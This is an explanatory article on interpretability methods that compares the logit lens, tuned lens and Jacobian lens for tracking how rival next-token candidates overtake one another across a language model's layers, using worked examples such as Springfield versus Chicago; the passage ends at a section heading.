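# How competing next-token predictions rise, fall and overtake one another across the layers of a language model

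## How a language model builds its next-token prediction layer by layer

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The text passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and the intermediate state after each layer already gives some continuations more weight than others. The continuation ranked first after a middle layer may rank lower after the final one. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, track these changes in ranking to find out which parts of a model produced its answer and, when the answer is wrong, at which layer the wrong continuation moved ahead.

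### From text to a running vector

The pieces are tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and its own way of splitting text into them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) first read off intermediate predictions from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for a current family of open models.

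The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, in a step called embedding. The list has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 7,168 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each position in the text then has one running vector, and every layer adds to it (48 layers in that GPT-2, 61 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

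A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) then transforms each position separately. It contains thousands of units, and each unit responds to some pattern in the vector at that position and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the response.

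Given the prompt "The capital of Illinois is", a language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. That stream starts as the embedding of "is", which contains no information about Illinois. Attention heads have to bring that information in from earlier positions, and some part of the model has to turn "capital" and "Illinois" into a preference for Springfield. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes attention as moving and combining information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and recall facts. This division is a tendency rather than a rule of the architecture.

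After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, then turns the vector into one score per token, called a logit. Each logit is the dot product of the vector and the token's column, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is large when the two point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

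### The prediction as a sum

Nothing in this process overwrites the residual stream. Every component adds to it, so the state after the last layer L is

x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where x(0) is the embedding, a(k) is what the attention heads of layer k added, and m(k) is what its feed-forward layer added. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. If u(w) is the unembedding column of token w, and normalisation is left aside for a moment, then

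logit of w = x(0)·u(w) + a(1)·u(w) + m(1)·u(w) + … + a(L)·u(w) + m(L)·u(w)

Each term in the sum that makes up a candidate's score is a positive or negative number, and it measures one component's contribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits the sum down to single heads, because the output of an attention part is the sum of its heads' outputs. Since the score is a sum, a prediction can also be followed across layers. Stopping the sum after layer 3, for example, and applying the same unembedding gives a provisional score for every candidate, which is the idea behind the logit lens.

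Even the first term alone gives a prediction. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. At best, such a model reproduces how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A trajectory for the Illinois prompt therefore starts from the tokens that tend to follow "is", which have little to do with state capitals.

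Components can only add to the residual stream, so information stays there until one of them adds its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Similarly, a token's logit falls when a component adds a vector that points away from that token's column in the unembedding matrix.

Normalisation complicates this a little. It divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, which depends on all the components together. Barez and colleagues handle this in the usual way. Because the divisor is a single number for a given input, they run the model, treat that number as a constant, and fold the remaining steps into the neighbouring weights. In RMSNorm, a variant that many newer models use, normalisation only rescales the vector, so it multiplies every logit by the same factor. This can change the size of a lead but not which token leads. A logit can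 also fall because the rest of the vector has grown, even if no component pushed it down.

Some recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* describes four parallel residual streams in place of one, with a small matrix that mixes them at every step. Unrolled, the state is still a sum, but each term is now multiplied by the mixing matrices of all later steps. Each row and column of these matrices adds up to one, so mixing moves content between the streams without changing their total. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash mixes its streams very little in the upper half of its 43 layers, so each stream there carries its contents forward almost as an ordinary residual stream would. Switching off the mixing in those layers raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.9%, compared with 41% for the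 lower half.

In *Attention Residuals*, Chen and colleagues of the Kimi Team (2026) went further and dropped the fixed sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each attention or feed-forward part instead receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes afresh each time. An output with a large weight at one depth may therefore have a small weight at the next. Trajectories in such a model would need a more careful reading, because a candidate's score can drop only because the weights changed.

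### Logits, softmax and the odds between two tokens

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary. With z(w) for the logit of token w,

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / [sum of exp(z(v)) over every token v]

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

p(A) / p(B) = exp(z(A) − z(B))

The odds between A and B depend only on the difference between their logits. Raising another token's logit lowers both probabilities but leaves their ratio unchanged. The natural logarithm of this ratio, called the log-odds, is z(A) − z(B). A log-odds of zero is a tie, 0.7 means roughly two to one in favor of A, and 2.3 means roughly ten to one. A's share of the two tokens' combined probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

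So a token can lose ground while its own logit rises. All it takes is a rival that rises faster.

The log-odds of A over B equal the dot product of the final vector with u(A) − u(B), which *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls the "logit difference direction". If a component pushes the vector along a direction that the two columns share, both logits rise equally and the log-odds don't change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has some 128,000 columns in 7,168 dimensions, so they cannot all be independent, and the columns for two cities in the same state may well have a good deal in common.

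Ferrando and colleagues point out that logits have no absolute scale, since adding 3 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A claim that a token "rises", or that some component raised its logit by 1.0, therefore needs a reference point. The average logit over the vocabulary is a natural choice.

### Springfield against Chicago in five layers

An invented five-layer model receives the prompt "The capital of Illinois is". Springfield is the capital and Chicago is the largest city. We assume that each name is a single token and that the average logit over the vocabulary is zero at every layer, and we ignore normalisation. The log-odds are Springfield's logit minus Chicago's.

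| After layer | Springfield | Chicago | Change in Springfield | Change in Chicago | Log-odds | Springfield's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | – | – | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 | +2.5 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.3 | +0.8 | −1.7 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.5 | 0.82 |

Up to layer 3, Springfield's logit quadruples, rising by 3.0, but Chicago's rises by 4.5, so Springfield's share of the pair's combined probability drops from 0.38 to 0.12. A plot of Springfield's logit alone would show a steady rise and hide this drop.

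Springfield overtakes Chicago at layer 4, where the log-odds rise by 2.5, from −2.0 to +0.5, because Springfield's logit rises by 0.8 and Chicago's falls by 1.7. Neither change alone would have put Springfield ahead. Without Chicago's fall, Springfield would still trail by 1.2 (4.8 to 6.0), and without its own rise it would trail by 0.3 (4.0 to 4.3). At layer 5 both logits rise, but Springfield's rises much more, and its lead widens to 1.5.

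A candidate can thus win in three ways: the model's components may raise it while its rival stays the same, lower the rival, or raise both but raise the winner faster. Layer 4 raises the winner and lowers the rival, while layer 5 is a clear example of the third way.

The log-odds alone don't show whether one candidate's logit rose or the other's fell. Their gain of 1.0 at layer 5 would be the same if Springfield had stayed at 4.8 and Chicago had dropped to 3.3. Distinguishing these cases requires both logits, recorded at every layer. A comparison of only the first and last layers shows Springfield up by 5.0 and Chicago up by 3.0, as if both had risen steadily at different speeds. It misses Chicago's drop at layer 4. Without that drop, Chicago would have stayed at 6.0, gained the same 0.2 at layer 5, and won with 6.2 to Springfield's 6.0.

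Someone trying to explain or repair a prediction by searching for whatever supplied "Springfield" would miss most of what happened at layer 4. Some attention heads mainly lower the scores of particular tokens.

The last column also leaves out every token except the two cities. A share of 0.82 is Springfield's fraction of the two cities' combined probability, not the probability that the model outputs Springfield. "The capital of Illinois is" can also continue with "a" or "located", and either token could be more probable than both cities at any layer without the table showing it.

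### Who decides which candidate is wrong

Chicago is the wrong candidate because the experimenter's answer key lists Springfield, but the model has no such key. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to give more probability to whatever token came next in the training text, and no logit is labeled true or false.

The correct answer in the Illinois example is a fact of geography, while in *interpreting GPT* it is the next token of the passage. When GPT-2 was given part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract, up to "model with 175", its final prediction was a comma, where the abstract has "billion". This counts as an error by the post's standard, but a comma after a number is not a false statement. A "wrong" prediction in a study of trajectories can be false or only different from what the author wrote, so interpreting an error depends on knowing which is meant.

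### Testing causes

The sum includes what each component added directly to a candidate's logit but leaves out its effect on later components. A head that copies "Illinois" to the last position might add nothing to Springfield's logit, but the later layers could not favour Springfield without it. To find such indirect effects, researchers change something inside the model and rerun the rest of it.

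Ablation removes a component's output by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Researchers then measure how the logits change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an internal state.

Activation patching copies an internal state from a run on one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", into a run on another, such as "The Colosseum is in", and measures how far the output shifts from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark they name, so a shift suggests that the copied state carries the landmark's identity. Ablating a state, by contrast, can also disturb what the prompts share, such as being English sentences about a landmark's location.

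## Decoding the candidates at each layer: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Applying the unembedding to an intermediate state gives every candidate a provisional score, but these scores may not be meaningful. The model never unembeds its middle layers, so training did not directly optimize them to be readable this way. Researchers mostly use the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. Each treats the state differently before the unembedding, and they sometimes give different results for which of two candidates is ahead.

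### One formula, three matrices

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, write lenses in a common form:

scores after layer k = U · norm(M(k) x(k) + b(k))

Here x(k) is the residual stream at one position after layer k, norm is the model's final normalisation and U is its unembedding. M(k) is a square matrix and b(k) is a vector. The three lenses differ only in where M(k) and b(k) come from.

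| Lens | M(k) | b(k) | What it takes to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity (no change) | zero | nothing |
| Tuned lens | learned, so that the scores match the final output | learned | training on tens of millions of tokens |
| Jacobian lens | average derivative of final-layer states with respect to x(k) | zero | derivatives on about a thousand prompts |

An invented example with a two-number residual stream shows how the readings can differ. The first number is Springfield's logit and the second is Chicago's, and the example ignores normalisation. After layer 3 the state is (1, 3). The remaining layers always swap the two numbers and then add 1.5 to the second, so the final state is (3, 2.5) and Springfield wins by 0.5.

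The logit lens reads (1, 3) directly as the logits for Springfield and Chicago, which puts Chicago ahead by 2. A tuned lens can learn both the swap and the added constant, so it gives (3, 2.5), the same as the final output. The Jacobian lens gives (3, 1), with Springfield ahead by 2, because a derivative captures the swap but not the constant. The later layers only swap the coordinates and add a small constant to Chicago's logit, but someone using only the logit lens would wrongly conclude that Springfield overtook Chicago after layer 3.

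In a real model, the remaining layers act differently on every prompt, so a single matrix per layer can only describe their average effect.

### The logit lens on GPT-2

The logit lens takes the model's vector at the last position of a prompt after layer k, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding to give each token a score. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting the output of every later layer to zero. A high score means the model would favour that token if it stopped after layer k.

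In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the fragment "an aut", "oreceptor" ranked first at an earlier layer, and "oregressive" overtook it later. After "model with 175", "million" ranked first before the comma overtook it. The top predictions in the earliest layers were often nonsense, or words that fit the context in little more than part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually near the top, even where another token still ranked first.

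GPT-2 behaved differently when copying a rare word. The prompt gave one thing people sometimes mean by "plasma", then began a second sentence that broke off after "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers, where it reached the top. Since the phrase before it exactly repeats an earlier one, it would not have been surprising for the word to rise earlier. At the position where "plasma" first occurs, later layers still ranked "plasma" strikingly high. nostalgebraist concluded that the model stores the word there and retrieves it at the end. Alternatively, the word may have reached the last position much earlier in a form that the unembedding doesn't pick up, and the logit lens alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

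The post offers two reasons why the logit lens should work. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so keeping the same coordinates is easier than changing them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the method will work for every model. A model whose layers each began by rotating the vector could produce exactly the same outputs as GPT-2, but the logit lens would return gibberish for it.

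### Models on which the logit lens fails

Some models come close to that hypothetical. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable candidates before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer in place. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the *input* token in more than half of the layers. For the Illinois prompt, "is" would then lead through most of the model, and the lens would not show how Springfield and Chicago compare in those layers.

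The lens is also biased, though this is less visible. Belrose and colleagues averaged over many texts the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary token, and compared these averages with those at the final layer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

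Such a bias distorts trajectories. If the lens scores "Springfield" too low at layer 10 on every text, the token will climb between layer 10 and the final layer on every text, so its climb on the Illinois prompt is not evidence that the model did anything with "Illinois". Tracking the same two candidates on unrelated prompts would reveal this. The bias also matters because researchers disagree about whether the common words that lead in many early layers are real predictions.

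Part of the problem comes from a few dimensions of the residual stream with enormous variance. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the rest. Even with those two removed, the statistics of the states drift steadily with depth and often change sharply at the last layer. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. Because of it, the unembedding, which fits the final state, fits states from earlier layers progressively less well.

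### The tuned lens as a forecast

The tuned lens corrects for drift by translating each layer's state into the coordinates of the last one:

TunedLens(x(k)) = LogitLens(A(k) x(k) + b(k))

Training leaves the model itself untouched. It starts with A(k) as the identity and b(k) as zero, which is the logit lens. The model then processes ordinary text, and at every position the training procedure compares the lens's distribution q with the model's final distribution p and adjusts A(k) and b(k) to reduce

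KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens w of p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

Belrose and colleagues trained the lenses for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and could train a full set in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. A lens trained on a base model also worked well on a version of that model fine-tuned for chat.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, not the correct next token. If GPT-2 is going to predict a comma after "175", the lens is trained to predict the comma, even if the correct token is "billion". This keeps the lens from learning facts that the model hasn't learned. A high score for a token under the tuned lens means that similar intermediate states tend to lead the model to favour that token in its output.

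Results from GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11, show how much difference the translation makes. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) ran both lenses on 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text and counted how often each lens's top candidate was the actual next token.

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
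| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so nothing remains to translate and both lenses give the model's own accuracy. The gap between the lenses is widest at layer 6, and the logit lens doesn't exceed the tuned lens's layer 6 accuracy until layer 8. A study that locates takeovers with the logit lens alone will therefore place many of them too late, by one or two layers out of only twelve.

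Balogh also recorded the layer at which the correct token first reached the top under the tuned lens. It did so at some layer for 47% of positions, but the model ends with the correct token on top at only 39%. At roughly one position in twelve, the correct token led at some layer but was later overtaken. Some of these early leads are probably luck, since a lens that often ranks "the" first will often be right. Balogh's individual examples show how much the timing varies between prompts. "Lincoln" leads after "Abraham" from layer 0, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the feed-forward part of layer 10, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, reaches the top only at layer 11.

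Belrose and colleagues used ablation to test whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the state whose removal most changed the lens's output, removed each from the model's actual state, and measured how the final prediction changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model were strongly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.89), and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This is good evidence that the two rely on the same information, but the effects are averaged over many texts, so they don't show that the lens's score for one candidate on one prompt is accurate.

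#### Skipping ahead

Training the tuned lens rewards any pattern that predicts the model's final output, whether or not the model has already computed that output. Take the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". A model that answers in two steps first works out "Mars" and then "red". If states that contain "Mars" in this context usually lead to "red", the tuned lens can rank "red" first before the model has computed it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. They judged it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting internal computation. An early lead under the tuned lens shows that the winner was already predictable from the state, but not that any component had already promoted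 it.

#### Two good lenses can name different leaders

Training also adds uncertainty to the tuned lens's readings. Pettyjohn and colleagues replaced the lens's full matrix with the identity plus a low-rank correction, a product of two thin matrices with far fewer parameters. On GPT-2 small, they also trained a version with as many parameters as the full tuned lens. This version and the full tuned lens matched the final output about equally well, with average KL divergences of 0.539 and 0.543, but they had the same top token at only 79% of positions, averaged over the layers.

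The training objective gives no reason to prefer either lens, but they disagree about the leading token at one position in five. With the correction that the paper recommends, which takes less compute, agreement with the full lens was 89% at the last layer and 57% at the first. An overtaking in the early layers that appears under only one trained lens deserves little weight.

The smaller correction matters because a full matrix per layer becomes very large in large models. Earlier trained lenses had stopped at models of about 20 billion parameters, and Pettyjohn and colleagues fitted 482 lenses to one with 70 billion. To save memory, one of their methods trains the lens only on the tokens that the model finally ranks highest, for example the top 256. This calls for care when studying rival predictions, because the lens isn't trained to score a rival that leads at layer 5 but finishes in 5,000th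 place. The method did poorly on early layers, and the paper offers a variant that also samples from the remaining tokens.

### The Jacobian lens and words the model may say later

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in July 2026. It measures how the model's final-layer states would change if the intermediate state x(k) were slightly different. These measurements form a Jacobian, a table of derivatives in which each entry is the rate at which one number in the final-layer state changes as one number in x(k) changes.

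For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues took a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. For every position t in a prompt they computed the Jacobian of the final-layer state at t and at all later positions t′, and then they averaged everything:

J(k) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂x(L, t′) / ∂x(k, t)

The Jacobian lens multiplies a state x(k) by the matrix J(k), then normalises and unembeds the result as usual, so its output is softmax(U · norm(J(k) x(k))). If J(k) is the identity, this is the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers. In some earlier layers, the Jacobian lens still gives interpretable words where the logit lens does not.

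*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a token's score as the dot product of the state with a fixed direction for that token, divided by a normalisation factor. As at the final layer, this factor can't affect which of two candidates leads, which depends only on the dot product of the state with the difference between their directions.

The lead means something different, though, because the average includes later positions. A word scores high if the state tends, across many contexts, to make the model say it at this position *or a later one*. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the final layers, the readout switched to "edly", the next token.

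"Edly" and "orange" never competed for that position, since an instruction about fruit gives the model no reason to write "orange" in the middle of "crookedly". A plot of the log-odds of "edly" over "orange" would still show a dramatic overtaking. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 during the copying, the top words went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" before the next token took over. "Nine" was the intermediate result of the calculation, not a competing prediction that "seven" overtook.

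In some settings, the words on the list do compete. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and applied the lens at the colon just before the answer. "Soccer" scored high, and the model gave that answer. Across fourteen such categories, the lens's ranking of ten possible answers correlated with their ranking in the model's output, more strongly at later layers.

To test whether the link was causal, they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the state, left the rest unchanged, and let the model continue. The model then named rugby. In 88% of such swaps, the new word reached the model's top five outputs. The Jacobian lens can therefore help study competing predictions if the position comes right before the answer and the candidates are alternatives of the same kind.

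Without those conditions, the lens is a poor guide to the next token. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) counted how many consecutive layers, working back from the last, had the true next token ranked first by the lens. The average was about one layer on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

The method is also limited to single tokens. Each direction belongs to one vocabulary token, so a name that the model splits into four tokens has no direction of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* extends the method to longer expressions. Barez and colleagues report that the most informative range is roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, takes all its readings at two-thirds of the depth.

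### Noise in the early layers, and attempts to remove it

In about the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise. Either the early states contain little information about words the model might say, or the lens fails to recover it. Theoretical and experimental results now both support the second explanation, at least in part.

Yan and colleagues started from a known result in statistics. If the states followed a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions), the average Jacobian would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the average future final-layer state. In symbols, with f(x) for that future state,

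average of ∂f/∂x = Cov(f(x), x) · Cov(x)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. Two errors separate a real model from this ideal: the remaining layers are not linear, and the states are not Gaussian. On Qwen3-8B both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output, in line with the noise.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the Gaussian assumption. Real states have a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. They instead ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, the size of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

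‖J(k) v‖ = a(v) · ρτ(v) · ρc(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on later final-layer states. The two coherence factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent that effect is across token positions (ρτ) and across contexts (ρc). ρτ is high for the topic of a document and low for the class of the next word, which changes constantly.

The theory correctly predicted the order of directions in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, but Ostrow and colleagues did not test it on larger models. If it carries over to language models, the Jacobian lens will systematically score a word that belongs to the topic above a word ending needed only once. Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses that weight the later positions by a wave of adjustable frequency, so that a researcher can pick out fast-changing information instead.

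Yan and colleagues tried to make the lens more selective by averaging only the largest 20% of the Jacobians, since a small share of position pairs accounts for most of their total size. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but it fell to 16.5 when they averaged only the largest 1%.

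They also tried to isolate next-token content by keeping only the derivatives within the same position. This barely lengthened the run of correct next tokens, from 0.94 to 1.00 layers, and the intermediate concepts mostly stayed visible. Dropping the same-position derivatives instead made both measures worse. Leaving out the derivatives at later positions is evidently not enough to produce a Jacobian lens for the next token alone.

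Changing how the derivatives are computed is more effective. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank et al., 2026) treats some quantities, such as the divisor in each normalisation, as constants during the backward pass, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens brings up "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens takes until layer 14. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appears at the token "Jordan" at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens.

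To test whether the R-lens shows the intermediate word earlier only because it produces words on weaker evidence, as the tuned lens does, Blank and colleagues removed the R-lens direction for that word from the model's state on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, this reduced accuracy much more than removing the corresponding Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. So the model does use the early content that the R-lens finds. The R-lens had no readout advantage on the smallest models tested, and its advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the biggest.

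In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) extended this approach with the J++ lens. They sort the states at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights, whose main effect is to discard clusters that give poor readings. They also adopt the R-lens calculation and filter out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J(k) in the formula above without further changes. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. They present this as an early result.

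Small models may be a bad case for this whole family of lenses. In the forum post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all eleven layers tested. Its ranks for the answer started above 11,000 and reached single digits only at the last layer. The lens was fitted on 30 and then 150 text sequences instead of a thousand. The larger fit changed almost nothing, so too little data is probably not the main reason.

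These results show that a claim such as "the candidate appears at layer 14" depends on the lens as well as the model. The "Japan" direction was important to the model's computation long before the standard lens showed the word. Comparing such layer numbers between two models is therefore safe only if the same lens works about equally well on both.

### Information that affects the winner but has no score

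A state can also affect which candidate wins before it favours any of them. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which capture a task such as "name the capital". A function vector is the average state on prompts that demonstrate the task minus the average state on prompts that don't, and it is added to the residual stream on a new prompt. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models (72 combinations) and expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens couldn't decode the answer.

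In ten of the 72 combinations, steering worked even though the lens almost never had the right answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. The most striking case was country capitals on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, but without the vector, the lens showed the right capital in at most 5.6% of cases.

Part of this gap is probably an artefact of scoring. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens had to rank it as the very next token. The 5.6% also comes from layer 32, the model's last, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. Even with the vector added, the lens figure for capitals never rose above 7.8%. In many of the successful cases, then, the capital presumably appeared a token or two later, or in a form the lens scoring didn't accept, so the count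 of ten is best taken as an upper limit.

A stronger decoder, a small neural network trained to read the states, found the missing answers in five of the ten combinations but, like the logit lens, failed in the other five. When the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had to give a word's first letter, the network had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time at layer 38, against 8% for the logit lens. A control network trained on shuffled answers reached 35%, so most of that success came from information in the states.

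Nadaf also reports that a tuned lens closed only one of the gaps. But that lens could only stretch and shift each dimension separately, and Nadaf trained it to reproduce the final state rather than the final probabilities. The full tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues can mix dimensions and might do better.

The vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations give clearer evidence. They steered some models with over 90% accuracy, but the unembedding decoded them into unrelated word fragments. On average, at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct outputs of any kind. These vectors seem to work like an instruction that later layers must carry out before any candidate gains from it. Springfield's logit could stay flat for ten layers while the model determines that the answer should be a capital, and a plot of Springfield's logit against Chicago's would not show this.

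### Choosing a lens for a question about rivals

The logit lens is usually enough for comparing two next-token candidates in the last few layers. On GPT-2 small, it is within three points of the tuned lens by layer 10. It has no trained parts that could add errors, and its scores split directly into each component's contribution. On an unfamiliar model, it is worth checking first that the lens doesn't just return the input token at the middle layers.

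The tuned lens is the better choice for finding when the eventual winner took the lead, if that may have happened in the middle layers. It is trained to approximate the model's final distribution, so the candidates it shows are competing for the same position. Its trajectories have also helped flag unusual inputs. Two equally good tuned lenses can disagree, so an easy precaution is to train two and keep only the takeovers that appear in both. The tuned lens provides only weak evidence that a component *caused* a takeover, because it tends to predict the final output before the model has computed it.

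The Jacobian lens and its successors are useful when one suspects instead that the early leader was never a competing answer. If "Chicago" leads at layer 12 but "Springfield" wins, Chicago may have been a competing answer, or the model may merely have represented it as a well-known city in Illinois. Either could produce a high score on the Jacobian lens. Swapping the directions for the two cities at that layer helps to distinguish these explanations. If the model then answers "Chicago", the two directions at least served as alternatives for the same answer. If it still answers "Springfield", Chicago's early lead probably had little to do with the outcome.

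The logit lens shows "plasma" arriving late in GPT-2. If a tuned lens already ranked the word high at the last position in the middle layers, that would suggest the information had arrived well before the logit lens could show it. Activation patching could confirm this by copying the middle-layer state at that position into a run on the same text with another rare word in place of "plasma", and checking which of the two words the model repeats.

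## Measuring when one candidate overtakes another

A lens applied at all 80 layers of a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens returns about ten million scores for a single prediction. Researchers reduce these to a few numbers, such as a candidate's rank, its lead over a rival, or the layer at which one overtakes the other. Each number leaves out some information, so whether researchers detect an overtaking can depend on which number they use.

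### Rank, probability and log-odds

A candidate's rank is its position in the vocabulary sorted by logit. It is the measure closest to what the model does, since a model without random sampling outputs the token ranked first. But a rank changes only when one token passes another. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium. The rank jumps around layer 15, where the correct name rises the last few places to first, but it doesn't reflect any other change in the logits. They consider such all-or-nothing measures better for confirming a hypothesis than for exploring.

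Probability has the opposite problem and exaggerates some changes. In the same plot, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a large jump in probability. With only two candidates, raising the log-odds from −5 to −3 increases the first candidate's probability from 0.7% to 4.7%, while raising them from −1 to +1 increases it from 27% to 73%. A takeover therefore looks sudden on a probability plot even when the logit difference changes at a constant rate.

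Probability can also hide suppression. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a paper on multiple-choice questions, notes that some components push an answer's logit below the vocabulary average. The logits show this, but after the softmax an average token and a suppressed one both have probabilities near zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also warns that probability can miss components with a negative effect. In its tests of factual recall on GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject's name also looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* still uses both logits and probabilities, partly because the scale of logits differs between models, which makes probabilities easier to compare.

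Log-odds are the natural way to compare two candidates, but they don't show where either one ranks among all the tokens. If Springfield and Chicago traded places at ranks 4,000 and 5,000, where neither has any real chance of being the output, the log-odds would cross zero just as they do when the top two candidates trade places. Recording the better of the two ranks alongside the log-odds is an easy way to tell these cases apart.

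### First and last overtaking

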